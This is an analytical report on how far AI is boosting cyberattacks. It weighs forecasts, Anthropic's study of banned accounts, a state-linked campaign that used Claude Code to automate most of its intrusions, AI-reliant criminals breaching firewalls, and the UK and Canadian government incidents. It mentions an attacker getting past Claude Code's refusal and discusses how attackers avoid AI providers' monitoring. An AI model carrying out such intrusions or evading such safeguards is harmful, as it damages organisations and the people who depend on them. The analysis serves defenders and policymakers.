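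News reports can also leave out a forecast's probabilities. In June 2026, Horne said NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, as quoted in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The summary at the top of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* says that hackers "will" do so. On NCSC's scale, "likely" leaves at least a one-in-four chance that it won't happen, so anyone who read only the summary would wrongly think NCSC was certain.

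The opposite mistake is to assume that a quiet period will continue. Suppose an attack costs criminals $500 by ordinary methods and $10,000 with AI, and the AI price falls tenfold each year. After one year the AI attack still costs $1,000, so hardly anyone has a reason to switch, but a year later it costs $100 and almost everyone does. An observer at the end of the first year would see no change in crime, even though the AI price had fallen by 90%. Real criminals would not all switch at once, but their use of AI can still rise much more suddenly than the technology improves.

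Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. CCS Insight and those who expected a wave after ChatGPT were too early, while AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. The lull after 2022 is evidence about chatbots that advised people who still had to carry out the attack, but only very weak evidence about agents that carry out the attack themselves.

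## What do reported incidents show, and what goes unseen?

To treat a reported attack as evidence of uplift, an investigator would need to know whether the attackers used AI, which stages they used it for, how skilled they were, and what they would have managed without it. Most public reports contain only some of this information.

Evidence that attackers used AI can come from an AI company's records of their requests, from files the attackers left behind, or from the speed of the attack, if it moved faster than a person could. The company's records are the most reliable. Speed is the weakest sign, because attackers automated parts of their work long before language models existed.

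The stage matters because AI may have helped with something that wasn't holding the attackers back. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the ransomware group FunkSec acknowledged writing some of its code with AI. But criminals can also rent ransomware from one another, so this doesn't show that FunkSec's attacks would have failed without AI. AI can also help in ways that hacking tests don't measure. CSIS describes North Korean operatives who get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the ordinary office work of three or four jobs at once.

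A real attack has no control group, so the best evidence of what the attackers could have done without AI is often their own notes, if investigators find them. An attacker who gets stuck whenever the AI's plan fails probably couldn't have written the plan alone.

### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

AI companies can see such failures and successes as they happen, at least in requests to their own models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations.

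| What the account used AI for | Share of 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Attackers therefore used AI mostly to prepare. The 6.5% figure may be low partly because few attackers got into a network, and those who didn't had no reason to ask for help moving around it. So the figure doesn't show that AI is of little use inside a network.

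Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these instead of multiplying them so that an account with no known victim could still score highly. They say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

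The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This figure is based on risk scores, not successful attacks, and the rise may reflect a fairly small change in behaviour. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of six points would be enough to produce this rise.

The 54 accounts that used AI to move inside networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call this use of AI the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Some of the association may result from the scoring method, because the system also scores individual techniques and gives more weight to the more harmful ones.

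Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now does highly technical work for people who lack the skill. That is plausible, especially since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which can carry out the work itself. But a beginner can ask for help with 16 techniques and succeed at none, so to show capability uplift, Anthropic would have to report how often the less skilled attackers achieved their goals.

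### Why banned accounts are not a sample of attackers

An attacker appears in the study only if they used Claude, Anthropic noticed and banned them, and the records contained enough detail to analyse. Attackers who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model themselves or avoided notice are missing.

Suppose that 1,000 attackers use Claude only to write malware and 200 others use it to move inside networks. If Anthropic caught and banned half of the malware writers and a tenth of the network intruders, the intruders would make up 20 of the 520 banned accounts, or 4%, although they are 17% of the attackers. The bias could also go the other way, because investigators may spend more time on serious cases and so keep fuller records of them.

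Better detection can also look like a change in attackers. In a hypothetical year with equal numbers of low-risk and medium-risk attackers throughout, Anthropic might at first catch 40% of the low-risk ones and 20% of the medium-risk ones, so a third of the banned accounts would be medium risk. If it then improved its detection of medium-risk accounts to 51% and changed nothing else, their share of bans would rise to 56%, as in the study.

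Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Detection would have to improve a lot to explain all of it, since in this example Anthropic becomes two and a half times as good at catching medium-risk attackers. The researchers also point to a shift in what attackers requested, with searches for valid accounts inside a network rising by 8.9% and phishing falling by 8.6%. But these figures come from the same banned accounts, so better detection of serious cases could have caused this shift too.

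The study is still strong evidence that attackers use Claude for certain tasks. At least 54 of the accounts used it to move inside networks, regardless of how Anthropic chose the accounts. The percentages are much less certain than the counts, because nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed.

### The espionage campaign

One group of attackers in the study got the maximum score of 100. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 and described its operation two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90% of the work.

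This case mainly concerns peak performance. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wrote in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that it appeared to be the first publicly known example of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended real targets. IAPS also notes that recent tests of leading models had found only limited ability to attack autonomously. The attackers may have put more effort into elicitation than the testers had.

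The "80 to 90%" figure is harder to interpret. If it refers to working hours, people had to do only 10 to 20% of the work, and the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. If it refers to commands, it is much weaker evidence of saved labor, because an agent can issue hundreds of commands between two human decisions. People still made the key decisions, as Jeff Sims of the security company Infoblox pointed out in *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that some security specialists doubted the figure. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic holds the records.

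The campaign's results are also unclear. Guru and colleagues say that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but IAPS describes the operation's impact as unknown. A state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked many of these targets with human hackers, so the campaign is better evidence of throughput uplift than of capability uplift.

The case also doesn't show that other attackers could have done the same. The group used a commercial product that anyone could buy, but it also built software that let Claude Code link the stages of an attack together, which few people could have done. In the account study, the group used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many. Guru and colleagues think the group's software made the difference.

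### Criminals who depended on AI

A criminal campaign in early 2026 is more informative about access. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's investigators rated the attackers' own skill as low to medium. They found that the attackers relied on AI at every stage, using models from at least two companies to write tools, plan attacks and work out what to do next.

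The attackers got in because the devices had weak passwords and no second login check, and Amazon saw no sign that they exploited flaws in the devices' software. They then took control of several organisations' login systems and tried to reach their backups, which often happens before a ransomware attack. Amazon doesn't report that they deployed any ransomware. Fewer than 600 organisations were affected, because some had several compromised devices.

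This is one of the few incidents with good evidence about what the attackers could do without AI. They left their plans and notes unencrypted on a public server, and the notes recorded repeated failures. When the standard approach didn't work, the attackers couldn't fix it or think of another, so they moved on to easier victims. AWS concludes that an operation on this scale would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

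That conclusion is reasonable, but it is an expert's estimate. Ordinary software can also try common passwords on thousands of devices, so AI probably added less to the break-ins than to what followed. Still, the pattern resembles RAND's trial, in which AI seemed to help novices mainly on the easiest attack chain. The criminals could fail often and still succeed because they could try targets across the internet.

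The breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 involved a more skilled attacker. According to CSIS, one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to speed up the work and research hundreds of servers, and achieved far more than they could have without AI. Claude Code refused at first, but the attacker got past the refusal and was attacking live systems within 40 minutes. Nobody knows how many other attackers gave up when a model refused.

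CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which judges that moderately resourced groups will probably benefit most from AI. These groups know enough to spot and correct the AI's mistakes, but used to lack the staff to work quickly or on a large scale. Less skilled criminals often can't tell when the AI is wrong. For example, two kinds of ransomware had the same encryption flaw because their makers had used the same AI tool.

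The criminals in Amazon's report had this problem too, yet they still broke into hundreds of devices. Whether novices or mid-level groups benefit more therefore depends on the measure. Novices may gain more in how many easy victims they can reach, and mid-level groups may gain more in how difficult an attack they can finish. Agents that correct their own work should also reduce the advantage of attackers who know how to correct it.

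### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November 2026, a cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution. It described the incident as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to CBS News' *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* (2026).

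Government officials expressed different levels of certainty that the attack used AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham first told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attack's speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said "we are confirming that it ...". Downing Street said only that the speed and nature "suggested" this. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, said the government "believed" it.

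The government has not said what the AI did, which agency made the assessment or who was responsible. "AI-enabled" could mean that an agent carried out the attack, or that a person used a chatbot to write a script. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) points out that the department's notice did not mention AI, and that McFadden would not promise to disclose everything, arguing that too much detail could help future attackers.

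An attack's speed is strong evidence of AI use only if attacks without AI are rarely as fast. Suppose 90% of AI-assisted attacks and 30% of other attacks are this fast. An investigator who initially put the probability of AI use at 50% should then raise it to 75%, while one who started at 20% should raise it only to 43%. The government may have stronger evidence, such as files the attackers left behind, but it has not published any.

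By 2 December, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had restored the online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, six days after an AI-enabled cyber-attack. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down, and that the National Cyber Security Centre was still investigating. Payments continued throughout, and the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data. The length of the outage is a poor measure of what the attackers achieved, because the department itself shut the services down.

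Canada made a similar announcement on the day Burnham spoke. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) describes several weeks of unauthorised activity on government networks that "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. Markovic's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the government confirmed a breach of its export permit system. KBY Technologies adds that officials took the system offline, restored it on 28 November and did not say whether the attackers had stolen data.

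Neither incident can currently support an estimate of uplift. Both governments have said, with different degrees of confidence, whether AI was involved, but neither has published anything about how much it contributed.

### Does AI mainly scale known methods?

CSIS argued in spring 2026 that fears of autonomous AI attacks were distracting people from the more ordinary problem that AI makes familiar attacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out. It said AI had not yet produced new kinds of attack. The attackers it described used AI to research targets and write phishing e-mails, then proceeded much as before.

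CSIS supports this with CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, mostly using existing methods. That figure can rise without an increase in total attacks. If a gang that carries out 50 attacks a year starts using AI, all 50 can count as attacks by an AI-enabled adversary, even if the gang attacks no more often.

CSIS also cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing e-mails as on traditional ones, which suggests that AI can make attacks more effective as well as save time. Phishing is an old method, so evidence that attackers use AI for known methods does not establish that AI gives them little uplift.

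Later incidents mostly support CSIS's account of attackers' methods. The AI-assisted attacks that NCSC reported in November exploited familiar weaknesses. Canada's statement similarly says that many of the methods and flaws are well known, but that AI helps attackers find and use them faster.

Reported incidents may show mainly familiar attacks even if AI has also made new ones possible. Investigators can easily recognise a known method, but they may miss an attack through an unknown flaw, or notice it without learning that AI found the flaw. The published incidents don't show that AI-enabled attacks are escaping notice in these ways on a large scale, but they couldn't rule it out.

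CSIS's claim that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" has held up less well. In the Mexican case, which CSIS considered more typical than the espionage campaign, a person directed every stage. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also describes attacks as "not yet fully autonomous" in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), published on 21 November. People still choose targets, set goals and oversee the operation. But machines now do more of the work in between, and research and break-ins that once took days or weeks can take minutes.

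The tools have also spread. The Canadian agency found that about 46% of the servers and other infrastructure it had identified worldwide as running AI hacking tools used the same toolkit. The developer stopped publishing the toolkit's code on 8 October, but people had already copied it more than 12,000 times. Microsoft reported that a group linked to China had used the toolkit against hundreds of organisations, and unidentified attackers have used it against Canadian organisations. State-linked groups and ordinary criminals may therefore be using the same free software.

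These numbers measure attempts rather than break-ins, and the Canadian agency notes that an organisation can be targeted without being compromised. Nor do 12,000 copies mean 12,000 attackers, since researchers and defenders download such tools too. CSIS also thought a significant gap remained between what AI could do in a laboratory and what attackers had, partly because Anthropic had restricted access to its best model. Open-weight models have since matched that model in some tests, so access restrictions are now a weaker reason to expect the gap to last.

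### Who can see AI-assisted attacks?

Even governments see only part of what attackers do with AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a mid-2026 essay, identifies six sources of information about AI in cyberattacks and examines who controls each one and whether it will last.

| Source | Who controls the information | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Governments, AI companies and testing organisations | Live defenders and the mess of real networks |
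| Defenders' use of AI to find flaws | Security companies, AI companies and network owners | Attackers' own tools and methods |
| Public hacking tools | Anyone can study them | Better tools that attackers keep private |
| Criminal forums and markets | Attackers, who can move to private channels | Skilled groups, which rarely discuss their work there |
| Forensic investigations | The victim and sometimes a hired investigator | AI use that leaves no trace |
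| AI companies' usage records | The AI company | Models that attackers run themselves |

Capability tests, defensive work and public tools mainly show what AI can do. To learn what attackers actually do with it, researchers depend on forums, forensic investigations and usage records. Private organisations hold most of the forensic evidence and usage records, and they choose which cases to publish. They may have good reasons to withhold a case, such as protecting a customer, but they may also prefer disclosing a campaign they stopped to disclosing one they discovered too late.

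Usage records are the most detailed source because they show exactly what an attacker asked for. Anthropic used them to discover the espionage campaign. But when an attacker uses several companies' models, as the criminals in Amazon's report did, each company's records would show only some of the requests.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no records with any AI company. According to the essay, attackers are likely to switch to open models once these are about as cost-effective as closed ones, once safeguards on closed models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best model. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, and that gap may therefore be the main reason some attackers still use services that can monitor them.

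Attackers who switch to open models may still be detectable, because many will have to rent servers or pay a hosting company to run the largest ones. A hosting company could keep records and look for misuse, but it may have less reason to do so than the model's developer, and an attacker can choose a company that doesn't.

As usage records become less complete, forensic investigations matter more, but AI can make them harder too. CSIS notes that investigators identify attackers partly by their language, coding habits and working hours, and that AI can hide all of these. Amazon's investigators recognised AI-written code partly because it was clumsy, and they identified the criminals' language from their notes. A better model would write cleaner code and could have written the notes in fluent English.

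Amazon learned so much about this case because the criminals had left their files exposed. More careful attackers would have left fewer clues about their skill and their use of AI. Detailed case studies therefore probably make the typical AI-assisted attacker look less competent than they are.

### Why reports can rise, and why silence proves little

The number of AI-assisted attacks the public hears about depends on how many occur, how often victims report them, and how often investigators recognise the AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. At that rate, if investigators recognised the AI in 20% of reported AI-assisted attacks, official figures would include 3% of all AI-assisted attacks. If investigators improved to 40%, the count would double even if the number of attacks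 stayed the same.

Investigators have probably become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks in 2026, since they have had more cases to learn from and more reason to look. This could account for some of the rise that NCSC reported since September. A real increase is still the more likely explanation, because cheap agents and free toolkits became widely available over the same months and Canada has seen a similar trend. But nobody can say how much of the rise is real without knowing how well NCSC could recognise such attacks before September.

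Reports can also fall while attacks rise. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, 80% of them through companies that monitor their models, and the companies catch and ban a quarter of those, or 200 attackers. A year later there are 2,000 attackers, but only 30% still use monitored models. At the same detection rate, the companies would ban 150.

It is therefore risky to infer much when a particular kind of attack has not been reported. In March 2025, Axios' *Malware's AI time bomb* reported that Mandiant, which investigates major breaches, had not yet responded to an attack involving truly autonomous AI. Six months later, Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, worded the same observation carefully, saying that fully autonomous end-to-end attacks "have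 not been reported".

Suppose that 1% of attacks use autonomous AI and a company investigates 500 attacks. If it always recognised the AI, the chance of finding no such attack would be less than 1%. If it recognised the AI only one time in five, the chance would be 37%, so finding none would be weak evidence that such attacks were rarer than 1%.

Mandiant's silence was probably more informative than this, because tests at the time also found that AI models were poor at autonomous attacks. When test results and incident reports match, each makes the other more credible. Models can now break into a demanding cyber range without help, so the same silence from investigators today could mean either that attackers aren't using the ability or that investigators aren't noticing it.

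Researchers could use honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract attackers and record what they do, to help determine whether attacks by AI agents are increasing. A honeypot doesn't depend on an AI company's records or on a victim's willingness to report, and it can still record attacks after attackers switch to open-weight models. If researchers ran the same decoys for several years with the same detection methods, a rise in attacks by agents would be much better evidence of a real increase than a rise in account bans or press reports. However, decoys mainly catch attackers who scan the internet for any weak system, so they would reveal little about a spy who has already chosen a target.
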